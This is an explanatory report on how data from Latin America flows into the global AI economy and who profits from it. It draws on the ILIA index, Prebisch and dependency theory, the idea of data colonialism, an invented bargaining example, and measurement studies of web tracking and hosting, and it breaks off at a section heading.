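# Latin America in the global AI data economy: how data leaves the region, who profits, and what governments can do

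## What the claim about Latin America and the data economy says

The data economy is the collection, processing, sale and use of data to make money and products, including AI systems. Latin America and the Caribbean has 8.8% of the world's people, 6.6% of its economic output and about 1% of its investment in AI, according to the *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026). But the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) estimates that the region, with 11% of the world's internet users, makes 14% of visits to AI tools. Most of the companies behind those tools have their headquarters in the United States or China. Many researchers, activists and officials therefore complain that Latin America supplies data, users and low-paid labour while others get the products, the profits and the power to set the rules.

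*Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, 2025) gives an academic version of the claim. It says the region "often plays a peripheral role" in the global data economy, where stronger foreign actors extract and exploit its data. "Peripheral" is a loaded word in Latin American economics, which divides countries into a centre that makes high-value products and a periphery that supplies the inputs and buys the results. Critics use "data extraction" to mean collecting data in one place to profit from it in another, on terms its sources did not set.

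The sentence is weak evidence for the claim. It appears in the discussion section of a survey of 100 people in 16 countries who do small paid tasks on Toloka, an online work platform, and its only reference is a 2023 newspaper article about Venezuelan workers. The survey covered careers, income, family attitudes and contact with other workers, but did not measure any flow of data or trace any income. The sentence is therefore best read as a clear statement of the claim.

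In a paper for a United Nations commission on science and technology, ECLAC (2026) makes a milder version of the claim, warning that countries may become "primarily consumers rather than producers of data-driven innovation". It finds many of the causes inside the region, including scattered public records, few specialists and little computing power. Critics worry that too much data goes abroad, while ECLAC worries that local scientists and firms cannot access the data that governments and businesses already hold. In São Paulo in December 2026, 24 countries approved a joint digital agenda, eLAC2028, which aims for the region to produce its own value rather than only consume technology, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026).

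### Three claims in one

The complaint makes three claims: data leaves the region, the value from it is created and kept elsewhere, and the region has little say over the terms. Each needs its own evidence because any of them can be true without the others.

A cross-border data flow is the movement of data to servers in another country, or access to the data from there. Whether data leaves is a technical question that investigators can examine through network traffic and contracts. A flow may be harmless, as when an exporter in Medellín keeps invoices on rented servers in the United States and loses nothing by it.

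Whether the value stays elsewhere is a question about value capture, the share of a product's income that goes to a given firm, worker or country. The evidence for this is in company accounts, wages and taxes. Copying data leaves the original where it was, so a foreign firm's gain need not be a local loss. Writers who see the exchange as ordinary trade don't see a loss, but writers on dependency, a condition in which decisions and technology controlled abroad shape a country's development, tend to. So do Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that taking data from daily life continues colonial appropriation in a new form, which they call data colonialism.

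The region's say over the terms depends on the agreement a user accepts, on national law and on the bodies that write technical standards. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough measure of its role in standards. The index's country sheets and method annex give the region an average of 92 points out of 100 for taking part in international organisations, but only 37 for taking part in the definition of standards. The region does better on national law, where ECLAC counts 11 of 19 countries with updated data protection laws and a dedicated authority to supervise them.

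### How data becomes income

Suppose Lucía, a primary school teacher in Bogotá, reads a recipe site on the bus. The site's owner has placed a tracker in the page, which is code from an outside company that records what users do. It records the recipe, her phone model and her rough location. Then she opens a free chatbot from a US company and asks, in Colombian Spanish, for a lesson on fractions. The app saves her question, the time and the thumbs-down she gives the first answer. Gathering these records is called collection, and a single record is worth almost nothing.

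The chatbot company then stores her question with a cloud provider, a company that rents out storage and computing in its own data centres. In this example the data centre is in Virginia, so the data has now crossed a border. In the sense used above, it would also have crossed one if the machines were in Bogotá and an engineer in California read the files. The cloud provider already earns money at this stage, because the chatbot company pays rent whether or not the chatbot ever makes a profit.

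Raw chats make poor material, so engineers delete duplicates and remove names. They also pay people to compare answers, mark errors or translate. This is data work, meaning paid human work that produces, labels or checks data for AI systems. It can bring part of the chain back to the region. For example, the person who judges whether the fractions lesson reads well in Spanish may live in Maracaibo. Among the workers whom Williams and colleagues surveyed, 35% mainly labelled data and 13% mainly translated.

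What remains is training data, the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns. During training, engineers run this material through the model many times while a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. This takes compute, the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. It is very hard to trace any part of the trained model to Lucía's question, and the model would work about as well without it. Without any Spanish text, however, the model would serve Spanish speakers badly. This gap between the value of one person's data and the value of everyone's data together is a large part of why people disagree about payment.

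Finally, the company sells subscriptions, advertising or direct access to the model for other businesses. One customer might be Lucía's own bank, which pays in dollars for a model to answer its clients. Colombia then imports a paid service built with data that left the country for free, which is the pattern critics describe as centre and periphery. One could also see this as less alarming, because Lucía got her lesson free, the bank cut its costs and the worker in Maracaibo was paid.

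The data companies collect does not always end up training AI models. Some companies let users refuse to have their chats used in training, and business contracts often forbid that use. Plenty of data earns money through advertising without reaching an AI model. Much training text comes from web pages and books, which raises copyright questions. Some countries have a text and data mining exception, which allows copying works for computer analysis without permission. According to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the index describes the lack of specific rules on such copying as an obstacle to training models within the region.

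The steps also require very different resources. Collecting data takes a phone and a signal, which are abundant in Latin America, while training takes compute, and Brazil alone holds 92% of the region's processing capacity, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026).

### Where data sits, who controls it and who profits

Arguments about "our data" often treat location, control and profit as one thing. The invented cases below pull them apart.

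| Case | Where the data sits | Who decides on its use | Who earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucía's chats with a US chatbot | United States | The chatbot company, within Colombian and US law | The company and its suppliers |
| Sales records of a shop chain in Recife, on rented servers | United States | The shop chain, within its contract with the cloud provider | Mainly the shop chain; the cloud provider collects rent |
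| Chats with a US chatbot that runs in a data centre near São Paulo | Brazil | The chatbot company, within Brazilian law | Mainly the company; Brazil gets some jobs and taxes |
| Hospital scans in Santiago, on which a foreign firm trains a model without removing them | Chile | The hospital decides on the scans, the firm on the finished model | The firm, and the hospital if it negotiated a share |

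Data localisation, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, would change where the data is held in the first two cases. It would have no effect in the last two, where the data is already in the country and most of the profit may still go abroad. In the shop chain case, it could raise costs for a Brazilian firm that now keeps both control and profit.

People in these debates also use the broader word "sovereignty", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Williams and colleagues define data sovereignty as the principle that data falls under the laws of the country where it is located or originates. These can be different countries with conflicting claims, as with Lucía's question, which originates in Colombia but is stored in Virginia. Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division for productive development, describes sovereignty as a country's capacity to decide,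 which means buying technology with good information and avoiding dependence on its suppliers. In 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), he adds that countries should not serve merely as territory for data centres, and should keep some room to manage the data inside them. That comes close to the most useful sense of data sovereignty, which is the ability of a state or community to decide how data about it is stored, used and shared. In this sense, the contract and law that govern a server matter more than its location.

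### An uneven region

In these arguments, "Latin America" covers countries in very different positions. The most detailed comparison is ILIA, the yearly index cited earlier, which ECLAC publishes with Chile's national AI centre, CENIA. Its three dimensions are enabling factors, research, development and adoption, and governance. The first covers infrastructure, data and skilled people. The second covers scientific output, innovation and the use of AI by companies, governments and the public. The third covers national strategies, regulation and international participation.

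The 2026 edition rates 20 countries on 126 sub-indicators. Its published scores fit weights of 40%, 35% and 25% for the three dimensions. For example, Argentina's scores of 52.7, 48.4 and 70.3 combine in those proportions to its total of 55.6. The third dimension, which covers laws, institutions and diplomacy, therefore makes up a quarter of the total. Without it, Argentina would score about 51.

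| Group | Countries and 2026 scores |
|---|---|
| Pioneers | Chile 71.4, Brazil 68.4, Uruguay 67.0 |
| Adopters | Colombia 56.8, Costa Rica 56.0, Argentina 55.6, Peru 52.7, Mexico 52.0, Ecuador 51.8, Dominican Republic 45.1, Panama 39.3, El Salvador 37.9, Trinidad and Tobago 35.5 |
| Explorers (all below 35) | Paraguay 32.6, Jamaica 32.4, and Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras and Venezuela |

Chile ranks first in the Latin American AI index, but Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reports that it trails countries in Europe and Asia in infrastructure, research and adoption. The 2026 edition of the index also compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore.

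Other measures rank the countries differently. In the 2025 edition, Peruvians made 6.0 visits to AI websites per internet user, Brazilians 3.2, Mexicans 2.1 and Venezuelans 1.1. ECLAC cites scores for open data availability of 66 points for Chile and 11.6 for El Salvador. Canal-AR reports that 27.6% of the region's large companies use AI, compared with 6.8% of its small ones. A Brazilian bank can negotiate terms with a foreign cloud provider that a small firm in Honduras could not get.

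### What the index leaves out

ILIA's figures need some care even for their own purpose. Official statistics on AI use are lacking, so the 2025 edition relied on web visits and activity in mobile apps. Where a country had no figure for active users of generative AI, the edition estimated one from the time and money that users spend on such apps, repeating regressions until the result stopped changing. In other cases it used the figure from the country with the closest income per head. For research spending, the Dominican Republic received Guatemala's score because the figure for Venezuela, a closer match by patents, was too old. Soto and colleagues disclose all this. Because of these data limits, the 1.2-point gap between Colombia and Argentina in 2026 should not carry much weight.

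Comparisons over time are even weaker. Venezuela fell from 13th place in 2024 to 19th in 2025, but the compilers changed the indicators between those years and warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. For 2026 they added the affordability of paid AI tools and measured compute more broadly.

The bigger problem for the claim about data is that ILIA measures how ready a country is to develop and use AI. No sub-indicator in the 2025 edition counts data leaving a country. The "data" part rates how available data is, how well institutions can handle it and what rules apply, so a country could send all its citizens' chats abroad without losing points there. The regional average for this part rose from 35.7 to 47.73 points, according to the ILIA website.

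Colombia might even gain points. Visits to AI websites and spending on AI apps both count towards the adoption score, so Lucía raises Colombia's score slightly each time she opens her foreign chatbot. Critics would call the same visit data extraction. Both descriptions can be correct, because the score measures use and the critics are concerned with the terms of that use, but a rising score doesn't show which matters more.

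A low score also doesn't mean that a country contributes little. Venezuela came last of the 19 countries in 2025, yet Venezuelans were the largest group in the Toloka survey, at 36% of respondents. Williams and colleagues caution that 100 people do not represent the region's data workers. Still, a country can have almost no AI industry and supply much of the labour behind other countries' systems. Tracing that labour, or where Lucía's question went, requires different evidence: the servers an app contacts, the contracts behind them, the pay of the people who label the data and the accounts of the companies that sell the result.

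## Economic arguments for and against treating exported data as lost value

Tracing Lucía's question to a server in Virginia would show where the data went, but not whether Colombia lost anything when it left. That is an economic question, and Latin Americans have debated a similar one since the 1940s, when the exports in dispute were copper and coffee. Critics of the data economy take much of their vocabulary from that debate, along with some assumptions that fit metals better than data.

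### Prebisch and the price of raw materials

In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch (1950) used British trade prices to study the terms of trade, the price of what a country sells relative to the price of what it buys. He found that they had worsened for exporters of raw materials. With 1876–80 as 100, the quantity of manufactures that a fixed amount of raw materials could buy fell to 85.8 in 1906–10 and to 64.1 in 1936–38. This contradicted the standard theory of the time, which held that these countries did not need their own factories because they would share in industrial progress abroad through cheaper manufactured imports.

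Prebisch used an invented example to show how this could happen. Raw material producers become 20% more productive and manufacturers 60% more, and each contributes half of the finished product. If wages and profits stay the same and prices fall with costs, both can buy 40% more finished goods. If incomes instead rise by 80% in industry, faster than productivity, and by 20% in raw materials, in line with productivity, raw material producers can buy 12% more and manufacturers 68% more.

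Prebisch thought that repeated booms and slumps widened the income gap between the centre and the periphery. In a boom, raw material prices rise faster than those of manufactures, and the periphery does well. At the centre, employers compete for workers and unions press for increases, so part of the extra profit turns into higher wages. Those wages don't come down in the slump, so the pressure to cut wages moves to the periphery, where workers are poorly organised and cannot resist.

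The economist Albert Hirschman called Prebisch's essay "the Latin American manifesto", according to ECLAC's *Essentials works*. Prebisch still wanted countries to expand their exports and use the income to pay for machinery and build industry. He also admitted that his figures took no account of improvements in the quality of manufactures.

Only part of Prebisch's argument applies to data. He needed a price for raw materials to show that it was falling, and Lucía's chats have no price. Import prices may also move in the region's favour. If AI services get cheaper as they improve, buyers in Bogotá receive part of the gain, as the old theory promised. Prebisch's explanation of who keeps the benefits of progress still applies. He argued that this depends on bargaining strength, and that a raw material can be indispensable and still earn its producers little.

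### Growth that depends on foreign technology

Writers on dependency adopted Prebisch's terms, as the historian Joseph Love notes, but some of them doubted that foreign capital simply held poor countries back. *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, a 1972 article by the Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, built on a book he had written with the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto. Cardoso argued that foreign firms used to take copper and coffee to sell in rich countries and had little interest in what local people could afford, but that this had changed. Manufacturing's share of US direct investment in Latin America rose from 7% in 1929 to 34% in 1968, and in Brazil it rose from 24% to 69%.

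Firms such as General Motors and Volkswagen now made their profits from local customers, so they needed some local prosperity. Cardoso concluded that foreign investment was no longer "a simple zero-sum game of exploitation". Countries could develop and stay dependent, because the technology for making the machines remained in the advanced economies, mainly the United States, and money flowed back there to pay for it. He also expected the gap between the sectors tied to foreign capital and all the others to widen within each country.

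This describes AI in Latin America better than Prebisch's price ratio does. The chatbot company wants Lucía's subscription and her bank's business as well as her data. Colombia can grow richer by using the chatbot while a company in California decides what the model costs, which languages it handles well and when to withdraw it.

In more recent work on control over technology, the Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap describes intellectual monopolies, firms that earn money by controlling access to knowledge that many other people and institutions helped to produce. The *Digital Economy Report 2021* from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, cites her work and explains how data can support this kind of income. Collecting and cleaning data costs a great deal at the start, but reusing the result costs almost nothing. A firm that holds the data can keep rivals out by technical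 or legal means, so it has a reason to hoard. The holder's products improve and attract more users, who supply more data. Economists call the resulting income a rent because customers pay for access to something scarce, at a price that has little to do with the cost of supplying it.

### Data colonialism as a different complaint

Couldry and Mejias, whose term is data colonialism, are less concerned with prices. In their account of historical colonialism, as summarised in Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024), colonisers took resources, set up unequal social relations that made the taking easier, kept most of the wealth that came from processing the resources, and spread ideas, such as racism, that justified all of this. Couldry and Mejias argue that the data economy adds new forms of these practices. Companies must first reorganise daily life to produce data, for example by moving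 conversation onto platforms that record it.

According to UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2019*, the United States and China accounted for 90% of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms, while Africa and Latin America together accounted for 1%. These figures are several years old, and they show where companies are based, not whether their value came from data taken elsewhere. UNCTAD also calls users' consent to data collection "highly debatable", since the terms are long and obscure and the only alternative is to go without the service.

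The two complaints call for different evidence. Better prices would answer Prebisch's complaint but not fully answer that of Couldry and Mejias, who object to companies treating social life as a raw material. Some people would still object to this even if every user were paid. The Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte, whom Mollema quotes, brings the two complaints closer together. She argues that one-way flows of data from south to north help to concentrate wealth in a few industrialised countries and leave the others technologically dependent. This is an economic claim, so it needs an explanation of how the data flows produce these effects.

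### Why raw data earns little and processed data earns much

UNCTAD explains most of that mechanism by separating raw data from "digital intelligence", the statistics, predictions and other products that firms make by processing the data. Firms can sell digital intelligence, and sales abroad can appear in trade statistics as services. Raw data has no comparable market.

A record is valuable only when compared with many others, and nobody knows in advance what it will be useful for, so companies collect many records in case they become useful later. Ownership is also unclear, because Lucía typed the question but the company's software turned it into a record. Buyers and sellers therefore have no reliable way to set a price. UNCTAD quotes the World Bank's finding that many attempts to set up open data markets have failed, although private deals are common in some niches, such as personal data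 for advertising.

Lucía receives a service for her data instead of money. International guidelines on measuring digital trade do not count data that nobody pays for directly, so Colombia's accounts record no export of data when she uses the free chatbot, though they do record an import when her bank pays for the model.

In 2021 UNCTAD described this exchange of free data for paid services as a new centre and periphery, with the United States and China at the centre and all other countries in the periphery. Unlike Prebisch's version, this one puts a developing country, China, at the centre and Germany and Japan in the periphery, although UNCTAD adds that rich countries in the periphery are far better prepared. UNCTAD sets aside data such as billing details and delivery addresses, which have always travelled with commerce and rarely cause trouble if digital firms follow the same rules as others.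 The invoices that the exporter in Medellín keeps on a US server mostly belong in this group.

### Copper leaves the country, but data is copied

The comparison between exporting data and mining fails in that data is non-rival, meaning that many people can use the same data without using it up. A hospital in Santiago that sends copies of its scans to a foreign firm still has the scans and can train its own model on them, whereas Chile no longer has the copper it exports.

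But data can also be excludable, meaning that its holder can stop others from using it. The company recorded Lucía's chats directly on its own servers and holds the only usable set, so a start-up in Bogotá cannot use them. UNCTAD likewise distinguishes a local firm that stores its records abroad but can still use them from a platform that gathers data from a country's users without giving domestic firms any chance to work with it. The second case can involve a loss, which must come from something other than the copying. There are three main possible sources.

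If the chatbot company gave the start-up a full copy of every Colombian chat, the start-up would still need engineers who can train a model and chips to train it on. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) cites the high cost of entry and the concentration of computing in few hands as reasons why unequal shares persist. UNCTAD reported that the United States and China had 70% of the world's top AI researchers, and judged that keeping data at home helps development only if the country can turn it into products. To the extent that missing skills and computing power are the obstacle, exporting data does not cause the loss, and Colombia would miss out in the same way if all the data were stored in Bogotá.

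**Returns to scale.** A producer has increasing returns to scale when its cost per customer falls as it grows. A hypothetical model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 per user with 10 million users, but 10 cents per user with a billion. A rival in Lima with equally good engineers but only Peruvian customers would have to charge more or lose money. UNCTAD also cites network effects, which make a platform more useful as more people join, and the difficulty of switching once users rely on several linked services. Large platforms have also bought potential competitors, as Facebook did with WhatsApp. Here too, sending less data abroad would not by itself make the Peruvian firm competitive.

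**Weak bargaining power.** Lucía could refuse to share her chats, but the company would hardly notice. It also has a much better idea than she does of what they are worth. Her neighbours' chats reveal a good deal about people like her, so refusing would do little to protect her. Governments have more bargaining power than users, but UNCTAD doubts that any country alone, least of all a developing one, could discipline the largest firms. If weak bargaining power is the source of the loss, the region is giving away data it could charge for, at a price that depends on how much a company would lose without it.

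### A worked example of what regional data is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the value of an AI model equals the square root of the amount of data used to train it. The square root is a simple way to express diminishing returns, where each extra unit of data adds less than the one before. If a company has 100 units, 10 of them from Latin America, its model is worth √100 = 10.

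Without the region's data, the company has 90 units and the model is worth √90, or about 9.49, instead of 10. The region supplied 10% of the data, but removing it lowers the model's value by only 0.51, or about 5%, because the other 90 units provide much of the same information.

The example also shows who benefits from combining data. If ten regions each contribute 10 units, the model would lose 0.51 without any single region's data, and these losses add up to 5.1. The remaining 4.9 comes from combining the data, and no region can claim it by threatening to withdraw on its own. Unless the regions act together, it tends to go to the company that combined the data.

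Suppose that customers in Latin America are worth another 2 to the company, which cannot serve them without regional data because the model would misread their Spanish and Portuguese. The total is now 12. Without the region's data the company keeps 9.49, so the region contributes 2.51, or 21% of the total.

| Invented case | Value with the data | Value without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
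| General model only | 10 | 9.49 | 0.51 (5%) |
| General model plus a regional market worth 2 | 12 | 9.49 | 2.51 (21%) |
| As above, but one of ten equal countries leaves and the others stay | 12 | 11.95 | 0.05 (0.4%) |

The last row assumes that the company can serve the whole region with data from the nine remaining countries. A single Spanish-speaking country that withdraws its data has almost no leverage, because the company can use data from its neighbours. If ten such countries each threatened to withdraw alone while the others stayed, the company's threatened losses would add up to only about 0.5, compared with 2.51 if they threatened to withdraw together. Brazil has more leverage than the table suggests, because no neighbour can supply much Brazilian Portuguese.

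The contribution of 2.51 is the most the company would pay to avoid losing the region, and a deal would normally settle below that. Suppose first that Latin America would lose nothing by walking away. If the two sides split the gain equally, a common assumption in bargaining theory, the region receives 1.26, about a tenth of the total. Now suppose its people get benefits from the chatbot worth 1 beyond anything they pay. The gain from a deal is then 3.51, and an equal split gives each side 1.76. The region's users already receive 1 of that through the service, so the payment falls to 0.76. A government's threat to shut out a free service is less credible when its people value the service more.

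Of the 2.51, 2 comes from the market, so most of the region's leverage in this example comes from its customers. A government can reach them through tax, competition or consumer protection rules without claiming to own any data. Withdrawing data is also difficult because data is non-rival. The hospital in Santiago keeps its scans when it exports them, but for the same reason a later withdrawal doesn't remove the copies already abroad. A region can usually hold back only new data, and new data matters more for slang, news and prices than for grammar.

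The results depend on how quickly the returns to additional data diminish. With a fourth root in place of the square root, the region's absence would cut the value of the general model by only 2.6%, and with no diminishing returns it would cut it by the full 10%. In real models, the returns vary with the type of data. Another million pages of English may add little, while a modest collection in Quechua could be enough to make a model work in that language. The market for a Quechua model is small, though, so a company may have little reason to pay for the data that would improve its model most.

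### Objections and replies

Many economists would reply that all this is ordinary trade. They argue, in UNCTAD's summary, that open data flows lower costs for consumers in poorer countries, push firms to compete and let each country specialise. On this view, differences in flows reflect differences in cost, the market will adjust them, and restrictions reduce the benefits for everyone. UNCTAD accepts that local businesses gain too, because they can use services they could not build, and some can use their knowledge of local traffic or search habits to compete with global platforms.

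The argument is strong on whether trade benefits both sides and weaker on how they divide the gain. In the worked example with no payment, the company gains 2.51 and the region's users gain 1. Neither would choose to stop, yet the users receive only 28% of the joint gain. Prebisch likewise objected to how the gains from trade were divided, and never denied that exporting raw materials was better than not exporting them. The claim that the market will correct imbalances also relies on prices, which raw data mostly lacks. Still, the argument seriously weakens the case for calling exported data "lost value". If the alternative to an unequal deal is no service at all, users have missed out on a better deal rather than lost something they once had. The size of their gains has to be measured, and a free chatbot could turn out to be worth far more to a teacher in Bogotá than her data is to the company.

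Another objection is that the colonial comparison obscures real differences. Historical colonialism involved seizing land, exploiting labour and directly controlling societies, and nobody claims that chatbot companies govern Colombia. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use the comparison to study AI in *Decolonial AI*, but warn that careless talk of centres and peripheries reduces people's lives to pairs such as "West and the rest". Leslie and colleagues also worry about repeating the split between core and periphery. Cardoso made a similar complaint earlier in *The Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States*, where he imagined a visitor from outer space attending meetings of Latin America specialists and deciding that the creatures there could think only in "binary opposites".

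Defenders answer that they mean a continuing pattern of power, which Mohamed and colleagues call coloniality, and that it can survive without soldiers or governors. This is a fair reply to the charge of historical ignorance, but it makes the theory less useful for explaining why Latin America in particular should lose. As UNCTAD reads Couldry and Mejias, companies or governments can exploit people through data in any country, so a teacher in Ohio is in much the same position as Lucía. To show that Lucía is worse off, a critic has to add something specific to the region, such as the weaker legal protection that Mollema mentions or the shortage of compute. Those other explanations then account for much of her disadvantage.

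The colonial comparison can also leave out people in the region who make their own choices. Some build privacy tools or campaign for collective control of data, and others run companies. Mercado Libre, the region's large online marketplace, collects and profits from its users' data, so foreign firms are not the only collectors. One reply is that such firms are exceptions, and UNCTAD does say that platforms from developing countries usually face "an uphill battle" when they try to grow. But dependency theory can account for these firms more easily than the colonial comparison can. Cardoso pointed out that local owners kept at least some control of export industries in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, and that some groups in each country shared the interests of foreign firms.

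Buying from a locally owned platform instead of Amazon keeps more of the profit in Latin America, but it doesn't give shoppers more say over what happens to their data. UNCTAD found that regional platforms such as Mercado Libre usually treat data much as the global ones do, on a smaller scale.

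## Data collected through websites, apps and chatbots

Mercado Libre's customers know which company they are dealing with, but when Lucía opens her recipe site on the bus, her phone also contacts companies whose names she never sees.

### How one page load becomes a profile and an advertisement

Lucía's browser first requests the page from the recipe site's server. The server sends back a file containing the recipe and a list of other things to fetch, such as pictures, fonts and a small program from an advertising company. The browser then contacts the advertising company's server directly, so the data goes from her phone to that company without the recipe site having to store it. The first request to the advertising company already includes her type of phone, usually the name of the site she is reading, and her internet address, which shows roughly where she is.

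The program next looks for an identifier, usually a cookie. This is a short piece of text that the company stored in her browser when she visited another site. Suppose it reads "user 48213". The company still doesn't know Lucía's name, but it can tell that this browser looked at school bags last week. Some browsers now block cookies from outside companies, so some trackers use fingerprinting instead. They collect details such as fonts, image rendering and audio processing until the combination is rare enough to recognise the browser again.

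The company's server records in user 48213's profile that the user opened a recipe page in Bogotá at 7.10 am on Tuesday. One page visit can update many profiles at once. HTTP Archive, a project that records how websites are built, found more than ten trackers on 27% of the sites it loaded as a desktop user.

If the page has an empty advertising space, the company can auction it while the page loads. It tells other firms that the space is on a recipe page and that the viewer is user 48213, who is on a phone in Bogotá and interested in school supplies. If a Bogotá supermarket bids $2.00 per thousand views and a foreign cookware brand bids $1.50, the supermarket wins and pays about a fifth of a cent to show Lucía its ad. The cookware brand pays nothing, but its agent has also received the description.

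The data may cross a border when the phone contacts the tracker, when the description goes out to bidders, or weeks later when the company copies its profiles between data centres. A researcher monitoring Lucía's phone can observe only the contact with the tracker.

### Trackers inside mobile apps

App developers rarely write all their own code. They add ready-made packages, called software development kits, to show advertisements, count users or report crashes. If Lucía's bus app contains an advertising kit, the kit starts when she opens the app and sends a report to the kit's maker.

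The advertising kit in an app can read the phone's advertising identifier instead of a cookie. Android and Apple phones each have one, and every app that reads it on the same phone gets the same value. The kit's maker can therefore link Lucía's use of the bus app to her use of a game or a pregnancy calendar that contains the same kit. Apple makes apps ask permission before they read the identifier, and Android users can delete it. The kit also shares the app's permissions, so if Lucía lets the bus app see her location to find the nearest stop, the kit can usually see it too.

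Apps are harder to study than websites. Researchers can examine a website by loading it in a browser that logs every request, but to examine an app they have to run it on a phone and decode its encrypted traffic. The large studies described here cover only websites, which is a serious gap in a region where many people go online mainly by phone.

### How much websites track Brazilians

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) is the best recent comparison of countries that includes one in Latin America. In January 2025, the researchers loaded popular websites from rented computers in ten countries, including one in São Paulo. They loaded the same 525 globally popular sites in every country. In every country except the United States, they also loaded 525 local sites, chosen by national web address, such as .br for Brazil. For the United States, the global list also served as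 the local one.

A program opened each site, waited 60 seconds without clicking anything, and compared the site's outside connections with a public list of known trackers. It counted each tracker's web domain once per site for each purpose, such as advertising or analytics. The researchers called laws "opt-in" if they require consent before tracking and "opt-out" if they allow tracking until the user objects.

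| | Brazil | Germany | United States (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-out |
| Enforcement, as the researchers rate it | Low | High | Medium |
| Local sites that contact at least one tracker | More than 90% | 44.6% | 93.3% |
| Average tracker connections per global site | About 9 | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| Global sites that show a consent banner | 46.2% | 73.8% | Slightly fewer than in Brazil |

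The figure of about 9 for Brazil is an estimate. Yu and colleagues put Brazil in a middle group with Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea, and their published averages imply about 9.1 connections per site for the group. Brazil had the highest average in that group on local sites.

Brazil and Germany both require consent before tracking, but Brazilian local sites contact trackers about as often as American ones. Global sites allow a better comparison because the researchers loaded the same pages in every country. About the same share of them contacted trackers when visited from São Paulo as from Berlin, but those visits set off roughly twice as many connections in Brazil. Site owners know where a visitor is and can adjust their sites accordingly. Of the 72 global sites that showed a consent banner in exactly two countries, 68 showed it in Germany and Spain. Another ten showed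 one only in Germany, Spain and Brazil, so a few companies treat the Brazilian rule as binding.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a privacy law has little effect until a regulator enforces it, and note that Brazil's regulator has mostly punished data breaches rather than tracking. This is plausible but unproven, because the researchers acknowledge that they can show only a correlation, and German websites may differ from Brazilian ones in ways unrelated to the regulator. A connection also doesn't prove that a site broke the law, since the receiving company may delete the data immediately. Google paid for the research, but the findings don't favor the company, which is the largest tracker in the results.

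Yu and colleagues recorded which companies received a connection but not where those companies' servers were, which is a bigger limit when asking whether data leaves the region. In the countries where they compared recipients in detail, the same few companies dominated, led by Google and Facebook. This is good evidence that US firms receive data about Brazilians, but it doesn't show whether the data left Brazil.

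In spring 2014, Falahrastegar, Haddadi and colleagues loaded the 500 most popular sites in each of 28 countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador, for *Anatomy of the Third-Party Web Tracking Ecosystem* (2014). Only one of the 20 most common outside services on the South American sites had its servers in South America. In East Asia, 11 of the top 20 had local servers, and in Europe four did. The region's reliance on foreign trackers therefore began long before chatbots, though the servers may well have moved since.

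### Who hosts the websites that Latin Americans visit

Besides any trackers it adds, every website needs a hosting provider to deliver its pages. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024) identified the hosting providers of the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries, using measurements from May 2023. It defines a country's insularity as the share of its popular sites hosted by a company headquartered there. The United States scored 92.1%, compared with 64.8% for Iran and 54.5% for Czechia. African countries averaged 3%.

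US providers hosted the largest share of sites in every country except Iran, Czechia, Russia, Hungary and Belarus. They therefore led in all 22 Latin American and Caribbean countries in the study, including Cuba and Venezuela, whose governments are hostile to Washington. But the lists contain the sites people visit in each country, including foreign ones. If Cubans read a lot of American websites, the US share rises even if every Cuban site sits on a Cuban server. The researchers raise the same problem with Slovakia, where they could not tell whether Slovak sites choose Czech hosts or Slovaks read Czech sites.

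They also measured how much a few providers dominate each country by adding up the squares of the providers' shares of sites. Ten providers with 10% each give a score of 0.10, while one provider with half the sites and 50 others with 1% each give about 0.25. Economists use almost the same formula to judge market competition. US antitrust officials call a market moderately concentrated from 0.10 to 0.18 and highly concentrated above that.

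| Score in May 2023 | Latin American and Caribbean countries |
|---|---|
| Above the world average of 0.143 | Trinidad and Tobago 0.176, Jamaica 0.170, Honduras 0.155, Nicaragua 0.154, Dominican Republic 0.151, Panama 0.150, Venezuela 0.149, Cuba 0.146, Brazil 0.145 |
| Below the world average | El Salvador 0.137, Haiti 0.136, Paraguay 0.136, Guatemala 0.134, Bolivia 0.134, Costa Rica 0.129, Peru 0.122, Chile 0.121, Mexico 0.120, Ecuador 0.119, Uruguay 0.107, Colombia 0.104, Argentina 0.093 |

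These scores measure concentration, not the nationality of the providers. Argentina's is slightly lower than Germany's 0.095, yet US providers lead in Argentina too. A country's sites can be spread over many companies, most of which are subject to the same foreign government.

The same research group repeated the measurement in May 2025 for the final version of the study, *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025). Most countries' scores had barely changed, but Brazil's rose more than any other, from 0.145 to 0.235, moving it from moderately to highly concentrated. The share of Brazil's popular sites using Cloudflare, a US company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, grew from 36% to 46%. Squaring those shares gives 0.130 and 0.212, so Cloudflare alone accounts for about nine tenths of the increase.

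Some of this may come from changes in the lists, since a country's 2023 and 2025 lists shared, on average, only a little over half their sites. Reliance on American hosts fell in 56 of the 150 countries between 2023 and 2025.

### A foreign company can serve data from nearby

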